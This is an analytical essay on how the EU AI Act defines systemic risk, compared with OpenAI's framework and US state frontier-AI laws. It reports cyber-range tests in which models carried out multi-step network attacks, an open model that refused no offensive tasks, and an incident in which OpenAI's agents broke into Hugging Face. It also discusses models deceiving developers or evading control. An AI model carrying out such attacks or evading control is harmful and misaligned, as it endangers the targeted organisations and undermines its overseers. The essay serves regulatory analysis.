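People and organisations that use an AI system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. A company can defend a general image generator by filtering requests and results, training the model to refuse, removing harmful material from the training data and responding to reports of misuse. The amendment's recitals add that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images.

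These conditions do not refer to the compute threshold, high-impact capabilities or the most advanced models, so a nudification app built on a small, old model is as illegal as one built on the newest. The final text applies to systems of any size but not to models as such, so it reaches a model's developer when that company also supplies the finished system. Its scope is therefore both broader and narrower than in Euronews's May report on the provisional deal, which described the ban as making developers of large-scale models directly responsible.

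The penalties are higher than those for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. On the first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such apps.

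Early results were poor. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a count by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which Politico reported and UA.News repeated in *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national bodies that should supervise the AI Act. Philipp Hacker, the lead author on the three readings, told Entrevue that the ban would make such content harder to create and at least force large companies to think more about safeguards.

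The EU thus prohibited a serious, widespread harm from less advanced models without widening the definition of systemic risk. The prohibition is stronger than a duty to assess and mitigate, and it applies to small companies that would never enter the systemic-risk class. But it covers only the harm it describes, and lawmakers wrote it after the tools had come into wide use. Entrevue dates their popularity to 2017. A duty to assess systemic risks in advance is meant to apply earlier, before anyone has described the harm precisely enough to forbid it.

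### Energy and water use

Data centres use electricity to run models, and the resulting emissions add to climate change. They often also use water to cool the machines, and heavy use can harm places where water is scarce. Unlike the other harms, these do not depend on what a model generates or on the user's intentions.

Hacker and colleagues argue that environmental damage qualifies as a systemic risk under the Act. The computing a model requires typically rises with its size, they say, as does its water use, so the most advanced models consume disproportionately more. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, use additional energy for each question. To show an impact on the Union market, they rely on work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on the economic effects of climate change.

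Of their three verdicts, this one follows most directly from the level reading, because it compares energy consumption and does not depend on the advanced model having more users. If an advanced model uses ten units of energy per answer and a small one uses one, the advanced model does ten times the damage at equal use.

The small model can still do more damage in total. With the same invented figures, 10 million answers from the advanced model use 100 million units, while 500 million answers from the small model use 500 million. A government that wanted to reduce emissions would care about the total, and might well look first at the small model, or at the data centres, whichever models they run. The inclusive definition could cover the small model only if its total consumption were large enough to do damage at systemic scale by itself.

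The relation between a model's ability and its energy use is not fixed either. Anthropic reports that its newest model matches or exceeds the previous one, Fable 5, on tests of multi-step programming at roughly half the cost per task. Cost is related to energy use but not the same, and a model that solves a problem on the first attempt may use less energy than a weaker one that needs five. Comparing models by energy per answer can therefore give the opposite result from comparing them by energy per finished task, and neither the Act nor Hacker and colleagues specify which to use.

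The wording of Article 3(65) also poses a difficulty, because energy use is not a capability. It comes from the computing needed to train and run a model. If an engineer found a way to run the same model on half the electricity, the environmental risk would fall by half and the capabilities would stay the same. The risk of weapons assistance cannot be separated from the model's capabilities in this way, because the dangerous help is itself one of them. Advanced models' higher energy use is therefore good evidence of greater harm, but weaker evidence that the harm is specific to their capabilities. The same objection applies on the presence reading.

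### The verdicts compared

In the table, "yes" under one of the three readings means only that the risk meets the specificity requirement. In the last column, "yes" means that the risk counts even in a less advanced model, if the damage is, or foreseeably could be, systemic in scale.

| Risk | Category reading | Level reading | Presence reading | Inclusive definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No for known weapons, possibly for new kinds | Yes, compared with clearly older models | Yes | Yes |
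| Cyber offence | No | Yes, while the most advanced models help attackers significantly more | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination at scale | No | Open: evidence on bias is mixed, and the "yes" from Hacker and colleagues relies largely on reach | Yes, if ordinary abilities count | Yes |
| False statements | No | Probably not, unless convincing errors do much more harm | Yes, if ordinary abilities count | Yes, if they damage trust in information widely |
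| Intimate images without consent | No | No | Yes, if ordinary abilities count | Yes, though the 2026 ban already applies |
| Energy and water use | No | Yes per answer according to Hacker and colleagues, but the link to capabilities is weak | Doubtful, for the same reason | Only if a model's total use is large enough |

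## How a known risk of a smaller model can become systemic

Several of these verdicts can change while the law stays the same. People who warn that a known risk could "grow into" a systemic one may mean any of three processes:

- Growth in capability: a risk first seen in weak models becomes severe in stronger ones.
- Growth in reach: each use of a model is as risky as before, but many more people or companies use it.
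- Diffusion: an ability once confined to the most advanced models arrives in cheap or openly released ones.

AI capabilities for cyber offence have both grown and spread within about three years. Researchers have also compared stronger and weaker models more directly on cyber offence than on most other risks.

### Growth in capability: cyber offence

In 2023, the best models could complete hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025, they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models.

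A single task is much easier than a whole attack, in which one failed step can end the attempt. AISI therefore also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. On one range, The Last Ones, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10.

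AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no planted route to the target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

This is close to the comparison the level reading requires. The models faced the same network, and AISI had switched off their safeguards, which the Commission also disregards when it classifies a model. But a range measures ability, while the level reading concerns probability times severity. Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to the attack and no cloud services, which most real companies use. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of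 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

Even so, these results suggest that the leading models are significantly more dangerous than older ones, so cyber offence currently counts as a systemic risk on the level reading. It still doesn't count on the category reading, unless a model attacking a whole network unaided is a different kind of risk from a model helping with one step of an attack.

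The inclusive definition differs mainly in that it can apply earlier. It could have covered the apprentice-level models of 2023 if large-scale damage was already foreseeable. Applying it early is useful because these abilities have grown faster than AISI expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had outperformed that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

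### Diffusion: how far open models lag behind

The most capable cyber models have so far been closed, so users can reach them only through a service the developer controls. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, reach similar capabilities some months later. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at 4 to 7 months for two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek respectively. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months.

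The lag is given as 4 to 7 months partly because two types of test gave different results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the cyber range result as weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges and many short tasks.

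Other estimates of the delay in cyber ability are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also judged GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a delay of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Estimates for the newer GLM-5.3 differ more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives about four, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

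Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind in general ability, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it counted back to the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average delay is six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it catches up with. Even six months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that are not public, and companies do not always release their best closed models.

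A model that trails by a few months can still be much less capable. On ExploitBench, which tests how far models get in developing attacks on known browser flaws, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reports. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the two assessments were not identical. Yet in Anthropic's tests, which The Straits Times also describes, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, close to Mythos's 14%.

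The verdict on the level reading can therefore depend on the choice of test as well as on the choice of older model.

### What diffusion does to the two definitions

Suppose that only a few closed models can complete The Last Ones, and that an open-weight model can do the same six months later, when the leading closed models can do much more. On the level reading, cyber offence is still a systemic risk of the leading models. The open model's risk falls outside the definition because the model is not among the most advanced, even though the same ability was part of a systemic risk six months earlier. The inclusive definition would count the open model's risk if attackers could foreseeably use the model to do large-scale damage.

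The ability may also be more dangerous in the open model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. Once a model's parameters are released, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, so the Commission's power to recall a model would do little about those already on private computers. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. The level reading cannot account for this added danger if, as suggested earlier, it compares models without their safeguards.

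A low price adds to the problem because people can repeat their attempts more often. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the most advanced models within a year.

Open release helps defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI regards the delay between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed systems. If that preparation works, an ability may do less harm when it reaches open models than it would have done when it was new. An assessment of the open model's risk would have to consider this instead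 of simply repeating the closed model's result.

Z.ai itself expected GLM-5.3 to pose risks. It announced that it would withhold the model's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An assessment of an open-weight model can change who gets the model only if it happens before release.

### The arithmetic of falling training cost

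Diffusion also happens because developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
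| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| Eightfold | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 years |

The last column uses the Commission's guide figure for general-purpose models. A developer whose model falls below that figure could normally assume that even the basic duties do not apply, although the model would be as capable as one at the compute threshold today.

Epoch AI's data on individual models allow a rough check of these rates. OpenAI used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher on Epoch AI's index with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth as many. This implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The true rate for GPT-4's level must be somewhat higher, since DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B, released 13 months after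 GPT-4's first release, scored within a point of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with about a ninth of its compute. This implies a fall by a factor of nearly eight a year, but Epoch AI marks its compute figure for Mixtral as speculative.

Such pairs reflect both progress over time and differences between companies. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after training it with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Three months later, a new version of DeepSeek-R1 had nearly the same score with about an eighth of the compute. Three months of general progress can hardly explain so large a gap. A model trained with less compute may also have learned from the answers of a model trained with more, in which case its own training compute understates the compute needed to produce its abilities. A threefold fall is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but the data do not establish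 the exact rate.

The compute threshold already treats models with similar scores differently. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148.2 and was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 with perhaps 6.6 × 10^25. The presumption covers GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, although their scores differ by less than the margin of error. Matching GPT-5 would not have put Kimi K2.5 in the systemic-risk class on capability either, because newer closed models had overtaken GPT-5 by January.

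### The moving-target problem

A model can also stop being one of the most advanced, and so lose its classification, while its risks and the products that use it stay the same. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a leading model that never changes would be about 7 points behind after six months. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how many points or months behind the leader a model can be and still count as "most advanced", so nobody can use such an index to tell when a model stops qualifying. Hacker and colleagues add that the concept becomes just as unclear if progress stalls, because many models would then be about equally advanced.

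Under the Act, a model above the compute threshold does not leave the class just because newer models overtake it, so the problem is less abrupt for large models than Hacker and colleagues suggest. The presumption depends on the compute used in training, which a competitor's new model does not change. Article 52 lets a provider contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but has no separate procedure for a model that is overtaken later.

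Smaller models are more likely to lose their systemic-risk classification as more capable models are released. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations may be classified only because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Once they no longer do, it fails the condition in Article 51(1)(a). If the Commission had designated the model, the provider could cite the newer models when requesting a reassessment.

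An ageing model could also remain in the class because of its training compute while its provider cites paragraph 34 of the guidelines to argue that it no longer has any systemic risks to assess. The old recruitment model could reach this stage when more employers than ever were using it.

The inclusive definition avoids the problem because it depends on the damage a model does or could do, not on its rank. EU platform law is similar. As Hacker and colleagues point out, the Digital Services Act applies its systemic-risk duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a rival's better technology does not release a platform from them.

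### Growth in reach and correlated failure

When more companies use the same model, the number of errors rises roughly in line with the number of uses. The errors can also begin to affect the same people.

Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of applicants from some group (the figures are invented). If the five programs make their errors independently, the chance that all of them wrongly reject the same person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it judges each person the same way every time, the chance is 10%. Among 100,000 applicants from the group who apply to all five employers, the number wrongly rejected by all five rises from about 1 to about 10,000, although the total number of wrongful rejections is 50,000 in both cases.

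An audit of any one employer would show a 10% error rate both before and after the change. The greater harm comes from the correlation between the errors, which an auditor can detect only by comparing several employers. In practice, the result would lie between the two extremes, because employers give a model different instructions and some check its rankings.

Hacker and colleagues describe this dependence on one model as a monoculture. They also describe correlated failure between different models. If several companies train models on similar data or with similar designs, the models may make the same mistakes even if none has a large market share. In finance, for example, institutions whose models react alike could all sell at once and worsen a fall in prices.

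They explain how such failures could happen, but they do not measure how often models' errors coincide in hiring, lending or finance. The size of the effect depends on that frequency. Their best-documented case, Grok on X, is good evidence that a familiar ability can cause mass harm when many people have access to it. It is weaker evidence of correlated failure, because the images came from many separate requests by people who wanted them.

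The definitions differ most clearly when a risk's reach grows. Under the level reading, wider reach never makes a risk specific, while the inclusive definition counts the risk once the damage is systemic in scale or foreseeably will be.

Correlated failure between different models is hard to fit into any of the definitions as the Act applies them. Article 55 gives each provider duties for its own model. A provider that assesses only that model will not see that five competitors' models reject the same applicants. Under the Code, signatories gather information from outside their own model, and Samwald and colleagues suggest market analyses and incident databases as sources. But their example of a market analysis covers other models' capabilities, and checking whether models make similar errors would require a separate comparison.

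### How much foresight the law allows

In Article 3(65), "reasonably foreseeable" describes the negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, not the link between the risk and high-impact capabilities. A provider may therefore have to consider an attack that nobody has yet carried out, if its model's advanced abilities make one foreseeable. But on the text alone, it does not have to treat a risk as specific to those capabilities today just because stronger models may make it so in two years.

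It is less clear whether future reach counts. The definition mentions impact due to the models' "reach" without adding "foreseeable", which suggests it means the reach they already have. But harm that will follow from wider use is also a foreseeable negative effect. For example, a company that has signed contracts to put its model into 500 recruitment programs next spring could hardly claim that the effects on applicants are unforeseeable because the programs are not yet running.

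The Code is more forward-looking than the Act. Its recital (g) deals with precaution, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. In it, signatories recognise that they should take into account the "extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories of models" when they identify systemic risks. Adoption rates concern growth in reach, and development trajectories concern growth in capability. Diffusion could fall under either, since developers make models cheaper and more people can then use them.

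Samwald and colleagues attach some concrete requirements to this principle. When a signatory reviews its Safety and Security Framework, it must consider how it expects to develop, release and use its models over the next 12 months. For risks with defined tiers of danger, it must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The suggested ways to gather information include forecasting compute use and algorithmic efficiency, the quantities behind the falling training costs.

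The specificity requirement still applies. A forecast that twice as many employers will use a biased model helps show a significant impact, but it does not show that the bias depends on advanced capabilities.

### Could nearly any risk grow?

One objection to the inclusive definition is that almost any fault becomes large if one imagines enough users or a strong enough model. For example, a chatbot that gets birthdays wrong could make a billion such errors if enough people used it. If the possibility of growth were enough, providers would have to assess every known defect as a systemic risk, and staff who could be testing for cyberattacks would spend their time on trivial errors. Companies would also be unable to know in advance what the law requires.

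Forecasts based on measured trends are uncertain too. AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, and three months later it estimated 4.7 months. At the first rate, task length grows about 2.8 times in a year, and at the second, about 5.9 times. AISI then could not tell whether the newest results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. A provider that relied on the earlier estimate in good faith would have expected less than half the growth that the later one implied.

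The objection shows that the inclusive definition needs to limit how much foresight it requires of providers. The Act and the Code already contain most of this limit. A provider could be required to count a growing risk only if it can identify what is making the risk grow, measurements show that this process is under way, and the risk would have a significant impact on the Union market at the scale expected within the next 12 months. The impact condition comes from Article 3(65), and the 12 months come from the Code's framework review. The measurement requirement is new, but it fits the word "reasonably".

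Wrong birthdays fail this test because the harm would remain small even if use grew a hundredfold. Help with cyberattacks passes because several institutes have measured models' growing ability to provide it and found that ability in open models too. The surname prejudice passes if tests confirm it and the provider's own customer figures show that recruitment firms are quickly adopting the model. It fails if the provider sells the model mainly for translation and has no sign of other uses. Under the current Act, a risk that passes the test would still have to be specific. The test could therefore replace the level reading only if lawmakers changed the definition or the Court of Justice read "specific" broadly.

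A 12-month horizon would miss slow growth at first, but regular reviews would usually catch it later, while the provider could still change or withdraw the model. This doesn't hold for open-weight models, because their parameters remain available as long as people keep copies, and other developers can add better tools or further training that the original provider never tested. For these models, the provider would have to make a forecast before release that covers the years in which people are likely to use them.

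## The case for counting only risks specific to the most advanced models

Under the frontier-only definition, an old recruitment model poses no systemic risk even if it harms thousands of applicants, which can seem arbitrary. The case for the definition has four premises: existing law already deals with known harms, developers should answer only for the risk their models add, only a few firms can afford thorough evaluations, and regulators can enforce a short list of risks better than a long one. The premises have different supporters, some of whom reject the definition.

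### New risks and existing law

The AI Act began as a law about how AI is used. Kutterer recounts that the European Commission's 2021 proposal set strict rules for high-risk uses and asked companies that supplied only a component to do little more than cooperate with the makers of finished products. EU governments later proposed duties for general-purpose models but still tied them to high-risk uses, so a provider could have avoided them by forbidding such uses in its terms. The political deal of December 2023 introduced the systemic-risk tier.

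The two tiers therefore address different sources of risk. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that a system is high-risk because of its intended use and predictable misuse, while a general-purpose model can be dangerous because of its abilities, regardless of intended use. For example, a system that evaluates job candidates is high-risk, but the model inside it may pose systemic risks even during training if it develops abilities that help it deceive people or get around safety measures.

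Supporters of the frontier-only definition can also argue that discrimination law, data protection law and the high-risk rules already cover unfair screening, whereas no law was written for a model that deceives its developers. The chairs of the Code of Practice reasoned similarly when they took discrimination off the compulsory list. Heim and Koessler also expect other rules to deal with part of the risk from models trained with little compute.

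Those other rules have large gaps, though. According to Kutterer, when the Commission made its 2021 proposal, it estimated that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications. Kierans and colleagues list education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration among the areas covered. Asking a general chatbot whether a headache needs a doctor falls under none of these. The EU has also postponed the rules for employment.

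A defender can reply that lawmakers should close such gaps when they find them, as they did by banning nudification tools. That approach works less well for a chatbot with thousands of uses, each too minor to deserve its own rule.

The premise could also exclude the risks it is meant to keep. Murder, terrorism and hacking were crimes long before language models existed, so existing law "covers" weapons assistance and cyber offence too. The test should be whether that law is enough. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could do more damage than any industry could pay for. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it, which helps victims get money quickly but does not reduce the damage. By the same reasoning, a court can order an employer to compensate a rejected applicant, but no company could compensate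 the victims of an epidemic, so someone has to examine that danger beforehand.

This is a better argument than the one about gaps in the law, but it depends on how severe the harm is, not how new it is, so it would apply equally to an old model that could help someone cause an epidemic.

The AI Act already has a way to avoid duplicate work. Hacker and colleagues discuss Recital 118, which covers models built into very large platforms and search engines that already manage risks under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act duties for these models "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover. This presumption does not change the definition of systemic risk. Recital 110 also lists the spread of illegal content among the effects of systemic risks, and content is illegal only if some other law prohibits it. So lawmakers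 probably did not think that coverage by another law stops a risk from being systemic.

### Marginal risk and the baseline problem

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. To estimate it, an evaluator chooses a scenario, such as a novice trying to make a known poison, and a baseline, meaning what the novice could use instead of the model. The evaluator then estimates the risk with the baseline alone and with the model, and subtracts the first from the second.

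The baseline is subtracted because restricting a model cannot prevent harm that would happen anyway. A model that only repeats a chemistry textbook may get an alarming score on a test of chemistry knowledge, even though it adds almost nothing to what a library offers. On the level reading, the AI Act itself requires such a comparison.

As the invented weapons figures showed, a frontier model adds far less risk when compared with a close rival than with a clearly older model. Repeated comparisons with the latest model can therefore hide a large total increase. Suppose a rule requires a full examination only if a new model raises a risk by more than 25%, and each model is 10% riskier than the one before. If companies always compare a new model with its predecessor, no model ever needs a full examination, even though the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original. If they compare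 it with the original model instead, the third release after the original is 33% riskier and needs a full examination.

Companies can also use one another's models as the baseline for measuring the risk their own adds. Suppose five companies offer models that each raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another and the chance is still 3%. Each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds nothing, but together the five have tripled the attacker's chance of success.

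A law can avoid this because it applies to all five companies at once. When lawmakers decide whether to impose a duty, they can compare the present world with one in which none of the five models gives such help. Defenders of marginal risk reasonably reply that some of the help comes from models the law can't reach, such as copies that people have already downloaded, and that any realistic baseline has to include those copies.

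Using two baselines is better than looking for a single correct one. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before a given year, can show whether a risk has become large enough to need assessment. A current baseline, the tools available now, can then show which measures would still reduce that risk. Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help for free, but the danger may still be large enough to justify better defences. The level reading does not specify either baseline.

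### OpenAI's "net new" criterion

A company that decides for itself which dangers to prepare for faces the same choice as lawmakers. OpenAI makes this choice in its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests for severe harm and what safeguards it then requires. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for the capabilities it tracks: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A capability has to meet all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

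The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Biased recruitment would be unlikely to qualify. Employers rejected applicants because of their surnames long before they had AI, so the risk is hardly "net new", though its scale may be.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion, which the first version had tracked, saying that it did not fit the criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but thought that this did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He also noted that the first version had described a critical level at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs or interests. A model at that level would surely be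 something new, even though people have always persuaded one another. A company that applies "net new" to a familiar category of risk as a whole can therefore miss a new danger within it, much as the category reading of the AI Act can.

According to AiNews, the framework also says OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes sense under the logic of marginal risk, because OpenAI's precautions prevent less harm once the same help is available elsewhere. But if every developer had such a rule, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

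OpenAI's own criteria do not limit what the law requires of it. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is one of the three Tracked Categories.

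In August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and its Astra model had approached a critical level of cyber capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its models were reaching thresholds that partly dated back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The "net new" criterion belongs to the 2025 version and may not survive the rewrite.

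### The definitions in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have turned a similar choice into law. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It regulates "catastrophic risk", and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results: death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

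- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's compute threshold. Foundation models are roughly what the EU calls general-purpose models.

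SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". In effect, this is a test of marginal risk, with sources outside AI as the baseline. If a recipe for a poison is on a public website, a model that repeats it does not create a catastrophic risk. But a company cannot use its own older model or a rival's as the baseline, because both are foundation models. This prevents risk from growing gradually without being examined, as it does when each model is compared with the last.

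The words "substantially similar form" probably matter too. A model that turns fragments from fifty technical papers into clear instructions for a beginner arguably provides information in a form that was not public before. The exclusion still has a weakness, because once someone posts a model's instructions on a website, they are available from a source other than a foundation model, and the exclusion then applies when the next model repeats them.

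The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that takes effect on 1 January 2027 has almost the same definition and the same exclusion, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the earlier version instead used the term "critical harm", which required death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

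The earlier version also covered some smaller models. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it included models made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Knowledge distillation usually means training a model on the output of a larger one to give it similar abilities at lower cost. The amendment removed this clause, which could have covered cheaper copies of dangerous models, while lowering the threshold from 100 victims to just over 50.

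Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the exclusions also match. The main difference is that Illinois will require the largest developers to pay for an annual independent audit starting in 2028.

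### Severity, novelty and model size

These rules often share the label "frontier", but they use three separate filters: severity (how much harm could follow), novelty (whether the model adds something that was not available before), and model size (how much compute went into training).

| Rule | Severity | Novelty | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Significant impact on the Union market", without a number | "Specific to" high-impact capabilities, with the baseline disputed | Presumption above 10^25 operations, with designation possible below |
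| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | "Severe" | "Net new" | Not among the five criteria |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Excludes information available in similar form outside foundation models | More than 10^26 operations, with further duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |

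A risk can pass any one of these filters and fail the others. An old model that can help someone make a known weapon may pass on severity but fail on novelty. The protein model ESM3 would pass on both if Qureshi and colleagues are right about its danger, but it is far too small for the American laws to cover. A new frontier model may do something harmless that no earlier model did.

The recruitment model fails all three of California's filters. Losing a job offer is neither a serious injury nor damage to property, and the rejections happen in thousands of separate decisions. Unfair screening is not one of the three kinds of conduct the law covers, and the model is probably too small. Removing one filter would not bring the model under the law, so novelty alone cannot explain why the law excludes it.

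The American laws are stricter than the EU's in some respects and looser in others. Suppose a new model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations gives expert-level help with a weapon, and several older models give the same help. California's law counts the risk even though older models also pose it. On the level reading of the AI Act, the risk may not be specific to the most advanced models. California's severity and size filters are narrower than the Act's, but its novelty filter is more inclusive in this case.

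### Who should bear the cost

Thorough evaluation is expensive, and part of the cost is no lower for small developers. A small company that wanted results as reliable as those of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would need about as many participants and as much time. The cost of monitoring, by contrast, depends on how much compute a company uses. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. A smaller company would pay less for the same percentage, but might find it no easier to afford.

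One reason Heim and Koessler give for using compute thresholds is that they place the burden on the best-resourced developers. A company that can pay for a very large training run can usually pay for safety tests too. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature said it wanted to track the risks of "the very most advanced" systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

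This concern shaped the law. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns: removing independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and adding exemptions, including one for information that models output. Several of the law's limits were therefore at least partly political concessions, rather than purely scientific judgements about danger.

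The frontier-only definition also doesn't match its premise, because companies bear the costs but the definition ranks models. One of the richest companies in the world could supply an old model to thousands of employers without having to assess its prejudice, while a small company that built an exceptionally capable model would have to assess everything on the list. If the aim is to protect small companies, a limit based on revenue would be much more accurate.

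California limits some duties to large frontier developers. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them, but only those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk is the same for both groups.

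A defender might answer that regulators have limited resources too, and that they would still have to spend time on a rich company's old models. Kutterer warned in 2024 that supervising advanced models would take substantial resources, and Heim and Koessler expect oversight to become more expensive as falling prices bring more developers above a fixed threshold. This is a good reason for the AI Office to start with the most dangerous models, but it does not show that the others are safe.

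### Short lists and measurable risks

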